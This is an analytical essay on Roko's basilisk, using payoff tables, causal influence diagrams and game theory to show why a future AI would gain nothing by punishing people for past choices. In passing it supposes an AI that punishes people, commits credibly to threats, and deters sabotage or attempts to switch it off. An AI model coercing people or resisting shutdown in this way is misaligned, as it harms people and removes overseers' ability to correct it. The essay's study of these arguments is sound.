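# Hypothetical incentives and causal influence in arguments about punishment by a future AI

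## The argument that a future AI would punish people who did not help build it

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a powerful future artificial intelligence (AI) that would punish people who knew it might come about and did too little to help create it. People who foresee this would therefore help now to avoid punishment. A user called Roko posted the idea in July 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, where members discussed AI and theories of rational choice. A basilisk is a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. According to LessWrong's page *Roko's basilisk*, the name refers to the supposed danger of hearing the argument, since on Roko's reasoning the AI would punish the people who had thought about it.

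Arguments of this kind conflate the effect of expecting a punishment with the effect of carrying it out. A driver who slows down for an empty speed-camera housing is responding to a fine that nobody will send, so expecting a punishment can change behavior even if no punishment follows. Roko needed more than the effect of expectation, because he wanted to show that the AI might actually punish people.

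### Roko's post

Roko came to the idea from a complaint about charity. In *Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden*, posted on 22 July 2010, he wrote that markets pay people for benefiting others, so even selfish people end up being useful. Charities have nothing comparable, he argued, and the incentives to contribute to them are "all messed up". The next day he posted *Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick*, which contains the basilisk. Yudkowsky soon deleted that post, but the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, quotes its central passage.

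Roko had in mind a benevolent AI. Yudkowsky had proposed that a safe AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), a hypothetical procedure for pursuing human goals in a way that leaves room for moral progress. If a single AI of this sort came to be in charge of the world, it would regard every day before its creation as a loss, because more than 150,000 people die each day and it could have saved many of them. It would therefore have wanted people to build it sooner. Roko's "ominous possibility" was that such an AI "may have precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (dangers to the survival of humanity) and who gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. To precommit is to bind oneself in advance to a course of action. The prospect of punishment would give donors an incentive that charity otherwise lacks.

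In Roko's scenario, people who had ignored existential risk would enjoy a world of "fun and plenty", while a good part of the people who had worked or donated to reduce it, "say, the least generous half", would live in hell. Giving more to escape punishment might not help. Roko thought the AI would be even more likely to want to punish someone who reasoned like that, presumably because such a person has shown that threats can influence them. He granted that this would be unjust and called it "oh-so-very utilitarian", meaning that an AI that adds up benefits and harms across everyone might accept the injustice for the sake of the lives saved.

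Many of the people who did not help would be dead by the time the AI could punish them. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the AI would therefore simulate them, first to predict what they did and then to punish the simulation for it. This threat is frightening only to someone who regards the simulation as themselves or at least cares what happens to it.

Roko also proposed a way for donors to avoid punishment, which gave the post its title. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, reality constantly branches, and Roko assumed that anyone who buys a lottery ticket wins in some branch. He suggested that a person who bought a ticket with a firm resolve to donate all the winnings would therefore meet the AI's demand by spending only the price of the ticket. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing this, he answered "sure".

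### Alice and Bob

LessWrong gives a simpler version with two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice acts first, before anyone has started Bob, a computer program whose source code she knows exactly. The code makes Bob do things that Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things that she dislikes if she has not. Alice is certain that Bob will run one day. She can therefore work out what each option leads to before she chooses, and paying looks better. Bob does not exist yet when she pays, so he has sent her no message and made no demand.

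If Bob's code made him weigh only the future effects of his actions, he could not influence Alice by threatening to punish her. Her choice would already be in the past when he acted, so he would not punish her for it, and Alice could see this by reading his code. The threat works only if Bob would punish her even though he would gain nothing from it by then. Roko based the idea that an advanced AI might act this way on unorthodox decision theories, above all Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, in which an agent may take account of a correlation between its own choice and someone else's even where neither choice causes the other.

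Alice has Bob's code and is certain that he will exist, whereas Roko's donors in 2010 could only guess at the design of a machine that might never run. Roko partly allowed for this. He thought the AI would single out people who had considered the argument, because they had a better chance of simulating its code in their heads. Yudkowsky doubted that any human knows enough to do so.

### The argument step by step

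With "the person" for someone who chooses now whether to help, and "the future AI" for the agent that may exist later and may punish, the usual form of the argument has five premises, each of the last three resting on what comes before it:

1. A powerful AI will probably exist one day, and it would have preferred to exist sooner.
2. People who expect it to punish them for not helping will help more.
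3. So the AI has a reason to punish those who did not help.
4. So it will punish them.
5. So people who know this should help.

The opening premise applies to any AI that could have served its goals better by starting earlier, and a benevolent AI that prevents deaths is the natural case. The claim that people will help if they expect punishment is about human psychology, and it could easily be false. One commenter told Roko that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of the Singularity Institute, LessWrong's parent organisation, sooner than they would bring in donations. Roko agreed and said he was on the mob's side. He also reported that one person at the institute had suffered "terrible nightmares" about the possibility of punishment. That is evidence that the idea can frighten somebody, but not that the fear leads to donations.

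Even if the AI had a reason to punish (premise 3), it may not actually punish (premise 4), because an agent can have a reason to do something and a much better reason not to. Yudkowsky objected that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that used them would not be the benevolent AI of Roko's story.

But the step from premise 2 to premise 3 needs the closest examination. Premise 2 is about how people's expectations affect what they do, while premise 3 is about an AI that exists only after those people have helped or failed to help. For their behaviour to give the AI a reason to punish, the punishment must be connected to the earlier help, and premise 2 connects only the *expectation* of punishment to that help. The story of Alice and Bob makes this hard to notice because it starts with a Bob whose code already makes him punish. In Roko's argument, nobody has written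 the AI's code yet, and the argument still has to show that the AI would punish.

### What Roko concluded and how others responded

Roko did not tell people to build the AI, though he is commonly reported to have done something close to that. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* describes the argument as a suggestion that people accept certain ideas about superhuman AI or pay for its development, and likens it to Pascal's wager, in which the fear of hell makes it prudent to believe in God. But the same article quotes a comment in which Roko gives the danger of punishment as a reason to replace CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". LessWrong likewise reports that he concluded nobody should ever build a powerful AI that reasons like a utilitarian about humanity's extrapolated values. It says the confusion arose because RationalWiki's editors had trouble following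 the post and mistook its criticism of Yudkowsky's programme for an advertisement.

The mistake is easy to make because someone who accepts the first four premises, and so believes that a certain kind of AI would torture people for not helping, could either help build it or see the torture as a strong reason to build something else. Helping appeals mainly to people who think the AI will exist whatever they do, which is why the word *probably* in premise 1 matters. Roko's post has elements of both responses. He wanted the field as a whole to choose a different design, but as a worried individual he had the lottery ticket as a way to help.

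Other users largely rejected Roko's reasoning. Their main objection, as LessWrong summarises it, was that an AI that already existed would see torturing people for past decisions as a waste of resources. Yudkowsky also found the argument unconvincing as it stood and listed further obstacles, including that the AI would do better to bluff. The user Gwern later wrote that "only a few" members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* focuses more on those few. It reports that some commenters complained that reading the post had made their own punishment more likely, and that some people familiar with LessWrong's ideas suffered serious distress even while fairly sure that the problem was silly. Neither site is neutral on the subject, but their accounts are compatible, since a mostly unconvinced forum can contain a handful of frightened readers, and neither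 account suggests that belief in the argument was widespread.

Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments within hours and banned the topic from the site for several years. He later said that he had never thought Roko was right, but had feared that some unknown variant of the idea might work. The ban made the basilisk famous, and many outsiders took the ban as proof that LessWrong's members believed in the basilisk.

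### Utility, policies and threats

The gap between premises 2 and 3 is easier to examine with numbers. The *utility* of an outcome is a number that represents how much an agent prefers it, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers more. When an agent does not know which outcome an option will lead to, the option's *expected utility* is the average of the possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing 50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected utility of −5. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes the usual set-up in decision theory, in which an agent has beliefs, expressed as probabilities or a causal model, and objectives, expressed as a utility function, and prefers the course of action with the highest expected utility.

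An *act* is what an agent does on one occasion, such as punishing a particular person. A *policy* is a rule for what the agent will do in each situation, such as "punish everyone who refused to help". An agent can hold this policy without ever punishing anyone, if nobody refuses. A *threat* is a declared or expected policy of harming someone unless they comply, where carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off. The definition includes expected policies because a machine that does not exist has not declared one. It excludes harm that benefits the threatener because the motive for that is clear. For example, a landlord who keeps the deposit of a tenant who breaks the lease gains money by doing so.

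Now suppose that the person's help is worth 10 to the future AI, and that punishing costs the AI 1. Helping costs the person 2, and the punishment costs them 100. Everything else counts as 0. (The 10 and the 100 belong to different agents, so there is no point in comparing them with each other.) The four possible outcomes are these:

| The person | The future AI | Utility for the person | Utility for the future AI |
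|---|---|---|---|
| helps | does not punish | −2 | 10 |
| helps | punishes anyway | −102 | 9 |
| refuses | does not punish | 0 | 0 |
| refuses | punishes | −100 | −1 |

Suppose a person is sure that the AI will leave helpers alone, and assigns probability *p* to the AI both existing and punishing them if they refuse. Helping has an expected utility of −2 and refusing has an expected utility of −100*p*, so helping is better whenever *p* is above 0.02. Premise 2 looks quite reasonable to anyone who thinks this way.

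The probability needed to justify helping falls as the punishment grows. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* preserves a remark Roko wrote some months after the deletion, in which he put the probability of the harm he feared at about one in 500. At that probability, a punishment of 100 has an expected harm of 0.2, and the person should refuse. A punishment of more than 1,000 would make helping the better choice, and the torture Roko imagined was surely more than 500 times as bad as a donation.

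Because *p* is the person's own estimate, it can be high, and lead the person to help, even if the AI would never punish anyone. The AI's payoffs in the table give the argument less support. The AI does best, with a payoff of 10, if the person helps and it punishes nobody. Once the person has refused, the AI can only get 0 by not punishing or −1 by punishing.

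## The expected punishment, the policy and the act of punishing

Punishing a refuser would therefore leave the AI worse off, yet people who present the argument usually say that the AI has an incentive to punish. The summary of Roko's argument on GreaterWrong, a mirror of LessWrong, is that a sufficiently powerful AI "would have an incentive to torture" anyone who imagined it and did not work to bring it about. "Torture" or "punishment" here can mean the punishment a person expects, the AI's policy of punishing, or its act of punishing a particular person. Premise 2 is only about the expected punishment.

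### Expectation, policy and act

| | When it occurs | What causes it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person's expectation | Before the person chooses whether to help | What they have read, heard or worked out for themselves | Whether they help, and how well they sleep |
| The AI's policy | Once its designers, its training or its own reasoning have fixed it | Whoever or whatever fixed it | What the AI does; also the person's expectation, if they can learn about the policy in time |
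| The act of punishing | After the person has refused | The policy together with the refusal | The welfare of the punished person, the AI's resources, and the behaviour of anyone who hears about it afterwards |

In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob's code is the policy, Alice's belief about what Bob will do is the expectation, and what he does to her if she fails to pay is the act. Suppose Alice reads the code and pays, and then a power cut destroys the computer before Bob runs. She has still paid the same amount. If someone had instead rewritten the code before she read it, so that Bob ignored her payment, she would have kept her money. The code therefore influences whether Alice pays, but Bob's later behaviour does not.

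Roko's donors had only his post as a basis for their fear, so their fear could be the same whether or not the AI would ever exist.

The payoff table illustrates how little the AI's actual conduct matters in that case. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that an AI will exist and punish them for refusing. Refusing has an expected utility of −10 and helping has −2, so they help. They do so whether nobody ever builds the AI, somebody builds one that never punishes, or somebody builds one that punishes every refuser. A more sceptical person who puts the chance at one in a hundred compares −1 with −2 and refuses in all three futures. An AI that punishes therefore gets the same help from these two people as one that doesn't, and punishing the sceptic lowers its own payoff by 1.

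This comparison varies the AI's conduct while holding both people's expectations fixed. If their expectations would have changed with the AI's policy, as Alice's would have, the punishing AI might have received more help. Even then, the policy would have made that difference through what they believed beforehand.

### What the belief alone has done

Nobody has built Roko's AI, so any effect that the argument has had on people so far has come from what they expected. There is a little evidence of such effects. Roko mentioned nightmares, but his testimony was second-hand and concerned one person, who wished to remain anonymous. Yudkowsky gave the risk of nightmares as one of his reasons for banning the post. His other reason was that he did not want to give "distant superintelligences a motive" to blackmail people who thought about them in enough detail. For these reasons, the forum lost a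 topic of conversation for several years.

Roko later wrote that he wished he "had never learned about any of these ideas". He had also said that he was using the lottery scheme from his post. If he meant it, buying a lottery ticket was the closest anyone in these accounts came to paying out of fear.

A more recent case is Ziz LaSota, who is associated with a group called the Zizians. The *New York Times* reported in 2025 that LaSota was preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. On her blog, which the newspaper quoted, she wrote that she had come to expect torture lasting as long as the universe, at the hands of "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s", if she kept trying to save the world. This is close to the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a benevolent AI punished people for doing too little. Someone who believed LaSota's version would have a reason to stop trying, rather than to give more as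 in Roko's. The quotation is good evidence of what she believed, but it does not explain what she later did.

The difference between the two beliefs matters for premise 2. A frightening idea about future AIs has no fixed effect on behaviour, because people can decide for themselves what the AIs would punish. Their versions can differ, since no such AI exists yet to correct them.

### Causal influence diagrams

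A later punishment cannot change an earlier choice. But the AI in the argument really would have been better off if people had helped, and explaining why that does not give it a reason to punish takes some care. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a method for questions of this kind. They studied which parts of the world an AI system could gain by influencing, and how much of the answer can be read off a causal diagram.

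A *causal influence diagram* consists of nodes joined by arrows, with no loops. A decision node stands for a choice the agent makes. A utility node stands for something the agent tries to maximise, and no arrows leave it. Every other node is a chance node, which Everitt and colleagues call a structure node. An arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second, and an arrow into a decision node means that the agent knows the first node's value when it chooses.

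One can find out what a node influences by imagining an *intervention*, which sets the node to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and lets the consequences spread along the arrows. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, gives the example of a sprinkler that is on half the time, with grass that is usually healthy when it is on and unhealthy when it is off. Anyone who sees healthy grass can be 90% confident that the sprinkler is on. But anyone who *makes* the grass healthy by transplanting good turf should still put the chance at 50%, because new turf does nothing to the sprinkler. Turning the sprinkler on raises the chance of healthy grass to 90%. The arrow runs from sprinkler to grass, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) states the general rule that intervening on a variable cannot affect anything causally upstream of it.

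Punishment under a policy of punishing refusers is like the healthy grass. Anyone who sees the AI punishing a man can infer that he refused to help. But if the AI punished a donor by mistake or spared a refuser, that would not change what he had done.

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a variable can matter to an agent. A variable has *value of control* if the agent would benefit from being able to set it directly. It carries an *instrumental control incentive* if the agent can gain utility by influencing it through its decision. Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and tries to maximise clicks. The user's original opinions have value of control because they affect what the user clicks on, so the system would benefit from being able to choose them. They carry no instrumental control incentive, because the user held them before the system chose any posts.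 The user's opinions after reading the posts do carry one, because the system's choice of posts can change them. For instance, the system might show posts that stir up strong emotions if emotional users click more predictably.

The formal definition compares two expected values of the agent's total utility. The first is the expected utility when the agent follows a best policy. The second keeps the agent's decision the same but gives the variable *X* the value it would have if the agent chose an alternative decision *d*, so that *d* affects utility only through *X*. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if the two expected utilities differ for some *d*, whichever best policy the agent follows.

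Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a directed path, following the arrows, runs from the decision to *X* and on to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to *X*, then *X*(*d*) is the same for every *d*, so the comparison can show no difference. They also prove that for any diagram with such a path, some choice of numbers produces the incentive. A particular choice may not, which matters for the person who is afraid of the AI.

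### The person's reason points forward

Suppose first that the AI will exist and will punish everyone who refused to help. In the person's diagram, the decision is whether to help. One arrow goes from that decision directly to the person's utility, because helping lowers it by 2. Another goes to a chance node, "the AI punishes this person", which also has an arrow to the person's utility. The punishment is a chance node here because the person doesn't choose it, though their decision affects whether it happens.

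So there is a path from the decision through the punishment to the person's utility. The best choice is to help, which gives a utility of −2. If the person still helped but received the punishment that refusing would have brought, the utility would be −102. Because of this difference, the person has an instrumental control incentive on the punishment. The incentive is an ordinary one, since refusing now would cause harm later, just as leaving a tap on would cause a flood. Anyone who accepts that a punishing AI will exist can reach this conclusion with causal decision theory, under which people should choose the act with the best expected effects.

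If the AI will never punish anyone, the incentive disappears, because refusing would bring no punishment. A frightened person may still help. Carey distinguishes incentives, which depend on how the world really works, from *intent*, which depends on the causal model in the agent's head. Intent is roughly the agent's reason for choosing one option over another. One of his tests for whether an agent intends an effect is whether the other option would be at least as good for the agent if that effect were guaranteed. If the frightened person were guaranteed not to be punished, refusing would give them 0 and helping would give them −2, so they help in order to avoid punishment. A hypothetical incentive is a reward or penalty that moves someone only because they expect it. In terms of intent, the person means to avert the harm, even if nothing in the world would have caused it.

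### The AI's reason would have to point backward

In the AI's diagram, the decision is whether to punish a particular person, and that person's choice is now a chance node that the AI can observe but did not set. Two nodes represent the AI's utility. One is the benefit it received from the person's help, worth 10 or 0, and the other is the cost of punishing, worth −1 or 0. An arrow runs from the person's choice to the benefit, and another runs to the AI's decision because the AI knows who refused. The only arrow leaving the AI's decision goes to the cost of punishing.

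The AI's decision has no causal path to the person's choice, and therefore none to the benefit. By Everitt and colleagues' criterion, the AI has no instrumental control incentive on the person's help. Someone who refused would still have refused whether or not the AI chose to punish, so the benefit is 0 in both cases.

The person's help has a high value of control for the AI. If three people in ten helped, the AI got an average of 3 per person, but it would have got 10 per person if it could have set everyone's choice itself. Value of control is a good way to understand premise 1, which says that the AI would have preferred to exist sooner. The AI can have that preference about the past, just as the recommender would be better off if its users' original opinions had been different. But premise 3 needs an instrumental control incentive, and even a very high value of control does not supply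 one.

In Everitt and colleagues' framework, an observation can improve a decision only if it gives the agent more information about the parts of its utility that the decision can still affect. In this diagram, the decision affects only the utility the AI loses by punishing, and that loss is the same whoever it punishes. The AI therefore does best by punishing nobody, and a list of the people who refused would not improve its decision.

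Yudkowsky made the same point without diagrams in a 2014 Reddit thread, reproduced on GreaterWrong, where he called it the "most blatant obstacle" to the basilisk. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) contains a matching result about intention. If no path leads from an agent's decision to an outcome, the agent cannot cause that outcome, intentionally or otherwise. An AI that badly misunderstood causation might still punish people in the hope of having been built sooner, but that would be a strange defect in a superintelligence, and Roko's argument does not rely on it.

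The diagram could be wrong. A benevolent AI would need an extra utility node for the suffering of the person it punishes, which would count against punishing. Other additions might favour punishing. Suppose the AI still needs help after it exists, and punishing one refuser in public would frighten others into cooperating. Then a path runs from the act through other people's fear to the AI's utility, and the AI could have a real incentive to punish. The incentive would be to influence those other people, and the punishment would not change the refuser's own choice. This case also has little to do with Roko's scenario, where the help that matters is help in building the AI.

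Carey warns that results about instrumental control incentives can depend on how the modeller describes the agent. He considers a program that learns which actions lead to reward in a task with two time steps. If the whole program counts as the agent, it may have an incentive to influence the state of the world at the second step. If only the part that picks the highest-scoring action counts as the agent, the same influence is a side effect, although nothing physical has changed. In the basilisk case, the result depends on which choice the decision node represents. If it is the choice to punish one person after they have refused, no arrow leads from it back to the refusal. If an AI that already exists is choosing a rule that people will read before they decide whether to help it, an arrow leads from the rule to their decisions. Some decision theorists would object more radically that an agent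 should sometimes consider more than what its choice causes. They could accept every arrow in the diagram and still deny that the arrows settle what the AI should do.

### Where the policy fits

Giving a rule its own node in a causal diagram helps show how the rule can matter when the acts under it cannot. *Mechanised* diagrams do this. For example, *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives every decision a parent node for the agent's policy, which fixes how likely the agent is to take each act in each situation. Changing the act on one occasion is then a different intervention from changing the policy.

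*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) applies diagrams of this type to situations with several agents. One example, taken from the economist Michael Spence, is a job market. A worker decides whether to go to university, and a firm then decides whether to offer a job, knowing only whether the worker has a degree. Getting the job adds 5 to the worker's payoff. Going to university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working and 2 if the worker is lazy.

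Suppose the firm's rule is to hire only graduates. Both kinds of worker then do better by studying, since they end up with 4 or 3 instead of nothing. The firm decides on each applicant after the degree, so its decision cannot have caused the worker to study. Workers study because of what they believe the firm's rule to be. If the firm announces that it will hire everybody, they skip university and keep the full 5. If it secretly makes the same change after they have made their plans, they study anyway and waste 1 or 2.

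Mishra and colleagues built their framework around this difference. Earlier work on such games assumed that either every agent knows about an intervention before choosing a policy, or none does. Their framework also allows for cases where only some agents know, because an agent can adapt its policy only to changes it knows about.

The person deciding whether to help the future AI is in the worker's position, except that the AI does not exist yet. A change to the AI's policy could alter the person's choice if they had some way of knowing about it in time. If they have none, the change is like the firm's secret change. Making the AI more lenient or harsher would then affect how many people it hurts, but the same people would have helped. Whatever the person knows about the policy, the AI's decision to actually punish them, like the firm's decision about a single applicant, comes too late to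 affect what they did.

### The switch from premise 2 to premise 3

Premise 2 uses "punishment" to mean something a person foresees while there is still time to help, whereas premise 3 uses it to mean something the AI does once that time has passed. The argument equivocates because it reaches its conclusion by switching between these two senses of the word.

The word "incentive" makes it easier to confuse the effect of expecting a punishment with a reason to carry it out. A speeding fine gives drivers an incentive to slow down because they expect to be fined, and the city has an incentive to collect the fine because it wants the money. If collecting a fine cost more than it brought in, drivers who expected one would still slow down, but the city would need another reason to collect it.

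Roko was more careful than some of those who retold his argument. In his post, the incentive came from the AI's precommitment, which is a policy and can influence people who know about it. A 2014 *Slate* article, which GreaterWrong quotes, is a better example of the mistake. The article says that if the basilisk saw that "this sort of blackmail gets you to help it come into existence", then as a rational actor it would blackmail you. But the basilisk can see this only once it exists. By then, any fear that helped bring it into existence has already had its effect, and hurting the people of the past would get the AI no additional help from them.

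Premise 3 resembles a true claim, that the AI would have been better off if more people had expected it to punish them. This is value of control again, with other people's past beliefs as the variable, and the AI cannot influence those beliefs, just as it cannot influence the donations. The claim gives the AI a reason to punish only if people would not have expected punishment unless the AI really was going to punish. That could be true of Alice, who has read Bob's code, but it is generally false because people can fear things that will never happen.

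### An invented monster and a dead aunt

A father tells his four-year-old daughter that a monster in the cellar grabs children who go down there alone. She believes him and stays upstairs. There is no monster, so there is no policy of grabbing children and nobody gets grabbed, but the expected punishment still deters her. Her father's story caused that expectation, and if he had told her that the monster was friendly, she might have gone down.

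Someone making an argument like Roko's would say that the monster has a reason to grab children who go into the cellar, because children who expect to be grabbed will stay out. This argument would fail even if there were a real animal in the cellar. Suppose a badger moves in. It could hurt a child, and it might well prefer to have the cellar to itself, but the girl's fear still gives it no reason to bite her brother, who went down yesterday. Any reason it has to bite comes from something else, such as wanting to drive off a child who is in the cellar now.

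In the second case the punisher is real and the threat is sincere. An aunt tells her nephew that if he drops out of medical school, she will never let him into the family's summer house again. He drops out anyway. Ten years later the aunt dies, and her daughter inherits the house and a letter in which the aunt asks her to keep him out. The daughter likes her cousin, and he has offered to pay for half of a new roof. If she keeps him out, she will lose his company and the money.

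The aunt's threat could influence the nephew only while he was deciding whether to leave medical school, and it failed. Whatever the aunt's daughter now does about the summer house, she cannot change that decision. If the threat had worked, he would be a doctor and she would have nothing to enforce. The case is easy to judge because one person made the threat and another decides whether to carry it out. A future AI would be in the daughter's position, able to choose what it does now but not to change what people once believed. This is easier to overlook in the AI's case, where people may credit the agent that punishes with the effects of the fear that came before it.

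The daughter might still have reasons to keep her cousin out. She may have promised her mother that she would, or she may have younger relatives who are thinking of leaving university and will notice whether the family means what it says. These reasons concern her promise and her relatives' future choices, not what her cousin did ten years ago. Her mother could also have given her a stronger reason by writing a will that leaves her the house only for as long as she keeps him out.

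## Threats that change behaviour: commitment, reputation and following through

If the aunt had signed a will with that condition while her nephew was still at medical school, and had shown it to him, he would have had better reason to believe her threat. Many threats work only with an arrangement like this, because the person making a threat usually gains little by carrying it out once it has failed, and the other party often knows that.

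### Working backwards from a refusal

Game theorists use *backward induction* to predict what rational agents will do when they act one after another. They start with the last decision, work out what the agent would do there, and take that as given when working out the decision before it.

In the example of the person and the future AI, the AI decides last. After a refusal, punishing gives it −1 and not punishing gives it 0, so it does not punish. The person can foresee this, so they expect 0 from refusing and −2 from helping. They refuse, and the AI gets 0.

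Another pair of plans also looks stable. Suppose the AI plans to punish anyone who refuses, and the person plans to help. This pair is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither of them could do better by changing plans while the other's plan stayed the same. The person would get −100 instead of −2 by refusing, and the AI already gets its 10 without having to punish anyone. But the person helps only because the AI plans to punish refusal, and the AI would abandon that plan if the person refused.

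The economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test in 1965. *Subgame perfection* requires each agent's plan to be the best available from every point the game could reach, even those nobody expects it to reach. The economics site Econlib describes it as a way to eliminate economically unreasonable equilibria. The AI's plan to punish fails this test because, after a refusal, the AI would do better by not punishing.

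A threat is *credible* if the threatener would want to carry it out when the time came. By definition, carrying out a threat leaves the threatener worse off than not carrying it out, so the threatener has to add something to make the threat credible to anyone who knows its payoffs and expects it to act on them.

### Binding oneself in advance

The economist Schelling (1980; first published 1960) argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people can gain power over an opponent by giving up some of their own options. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees the smoke knows that the army will have to fight. Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a famous book on game theory, not the book itself.

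Suppose the AI already exists and can commit itself before the person decides. It gives a trustee a deposit worth 5, which the trustee will keep if the AI doesn't punish a refusal. After a refusal, the AI would get −1 by punishing and −5 by not punishing, so it would punish. The person, who has seen the trustee's contract, compares −2 for helping with −100 for refusing, and helps. The AI gets its deposit back along with the 10, without punishing anyone. Any deposit worth more than 1 would have had the same effect.

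Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. Burning the bridge reduces the army's freedom of action, while the deposit changes the AI's payoffs. Manipulating risk can mean starting something that might get out of control, so that the opponent has to fear harm that happens by accident as well as harm that is chosen.

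The threatener may even have more to lose than the other party. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling mentions people who walk against traffic lights on busy streets. A collision would hurt the pedestrian far more than the driver, but a driver who believes the pedestrian will keep walking has to brake.

The deposit can change the person's choice only if they learn of it before choosing. If the AI makes the deposit in secret, the person refuses just as before, and the AI must then either pay 1 to punish them or lose 5. This leaves the AI worse off than if it had made no commitment. The same is true if the person learns of the commitment only after refusing.

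Committing can be worthwhile even if most people will ignore it. Suppose the AI faces ten people who would all refuse without a commitment, and it makes a visible deposit for each of them. If one person gives in, the AI gains 10, and punishing the other nine uses up 1 each, so it ends up with 1 instead of 0. This is a good reason to commit beforehand, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to punish the nine once they have refused, because it already has its 10 and punishing them only uses up most of it. The AI needs the deposits because it would otherwise change its mind at this point.

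### Reputation

Someone who faces a series of opponents may not need a deposit. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If the competitor stays out, it gets 1 and the chain gets 5. If it enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each 2, or start a price war, which leaves both with 0.

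A manager with common sense would probably fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest. If price wars in three towns kept competitors out of the other 17, the chain would earn 85, compared with 40 from sharing the market in all 20.

Backward induction gives a different answer. In the last town, the chain has no competitors left to deter, so it will share the market whatever it has done before. The competitor in the 19th town knows this. A price war in that town could not influence the last competitor, so the chain will share the market there too. *Reputation and Repeated Games* follows the same reasoning back through every town to the first, where the chain also shares the market.

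Selten was disturbed that this result conflicted with plausible behaviour, and he thought that explaining what people really do would require a theory of limited rationality. But the result also depends on every competitor being certain of the chain's payoffs. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied variations in which competitors are less well informed. In their version the chain gets 0 if it gives in to a competitor and −1 if it fights, the same payoffs the AI gets after a refusal. If competitors have a little doubt about the chain's motives, it can be worthwhile for the chain to fight the early ones.

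Suppose an AI already exists and asks two people in turn for help. Both think there is a 3% chance that it is a fanatic that punishes every refuser, even when doing so leaves it worse off. In fact it is an ordinary AI with the usual payoffs. If the first person refuses and the AI spares them, the second person learns that it is not a fanatic and refuses as well. If the AI punishes the first refuser, the second person learns nothing, because an ordinary AI that cared about its reputation would have done the same. The second person still thinks there is a 3% chance that the AI is a fanatic, and helping is the better choice above 2%, so they help. Punishing the first person lowers the AI's payoff by 1, and the second person's help raises it by 10.

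The first person can foresee this and so has good reason to help too. The AI may therefore never need to punish anyone. If the second person did refuse, an ordinary AI would not punish them, because there would be nobody left to influence.

### Punishing one person to influence others

Criminal punishment deters people in a similar way. Someone thinking of stealing a bicycle may decide against it because the law threatens thieves with prison. If they steal it anyway, a prison sentence cannot undo the theft, but it may deter other people who hear about it, and perhaps the thief after release. If courts stopped sentencing thieves because every theft was already in the past, people would notice, and the threat would soon lose its force.

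The legal theorist Finkelstein, in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, distinguishes harming someone to make a wrongful act impossible from threatening to harm them so that they decide against it. It can be permissible to make a threat, she notes, even if it would not ordinarily be permissible to carry it out. Her example is a military commander who threatens an enemy with disproportionate retaliation. A court that sentences a thief is in a later position than either of these, since the theft has already happened. Deterrence gives it a reason to pass sentence only if the sentence can influence what somebody does afterwards. (Retribution or keeping a dangerous person locked up may be further reasons, but they do not depend on the threat.)

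A future AI could have the same kind of reason. Suppose it is already running and loses 1 unit of value by punishing someone who refused to help. If 1,000 people hear about the punishment and each becomes one percentage point more likely to give the AI help worth 10 units, its expected gain is 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 = 100 units. Such an AI might punish quite freely, at least if it did not care about the people it hurt. It could also use punishment to discourage sabotage or attempts to switch it off.

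The gain from punishing people cannot include the AI's own earlier creation, and it depends on people finding out about the punishment. In Roko's story, the AI may have to simulate people who died long ago, and nobody would learn anything from private torture inside a computer. The AI could publish a report of the torture, but the report could influence people whether or not the torture had happened.

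The AI would also have to choose victims whose punishment would influence its audience. Someone considering sabotage next week will probably learn more from the punishment of last week's saboteur than from the punishment of someone who didn't donate to a charity in 2010. Punishing the non-donor might at most encourage people to help build a later AI, if the present one wanted a successor.

### Committing before one exists

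The aunt, the chain store and the legislature all exist when the people they want to influence are deciding what to do. The nephew could have read the will, the competitors can watch a price war in the next town, and a would-be thief can look up the law. Roko's AI does not exist while people are deciding whether to help build it, so it cannot sign a contract or set an example then. Once it exists, it can commit itself as firmly as it likes, but by then people have already either helped build it or not.

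Roko's suggestion that the AI might have precommitted does not address this difficulty. People alive now could commit the AI to punishing by deliberately building it to do so, but the threat would then be theirs. Without such a commitment, the person being threatened has to guess what the AI will be like.

Recent promises by an AI developer make a useful comparison, because the party making the promise already exists. In *Commitments on Model Deprecation and Preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company lasts. Weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and the company could use them to run the model again. Anthropic also said it would interview models when it withdrew them. *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes the company's account of a trial with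 Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who had become attached to particular models.

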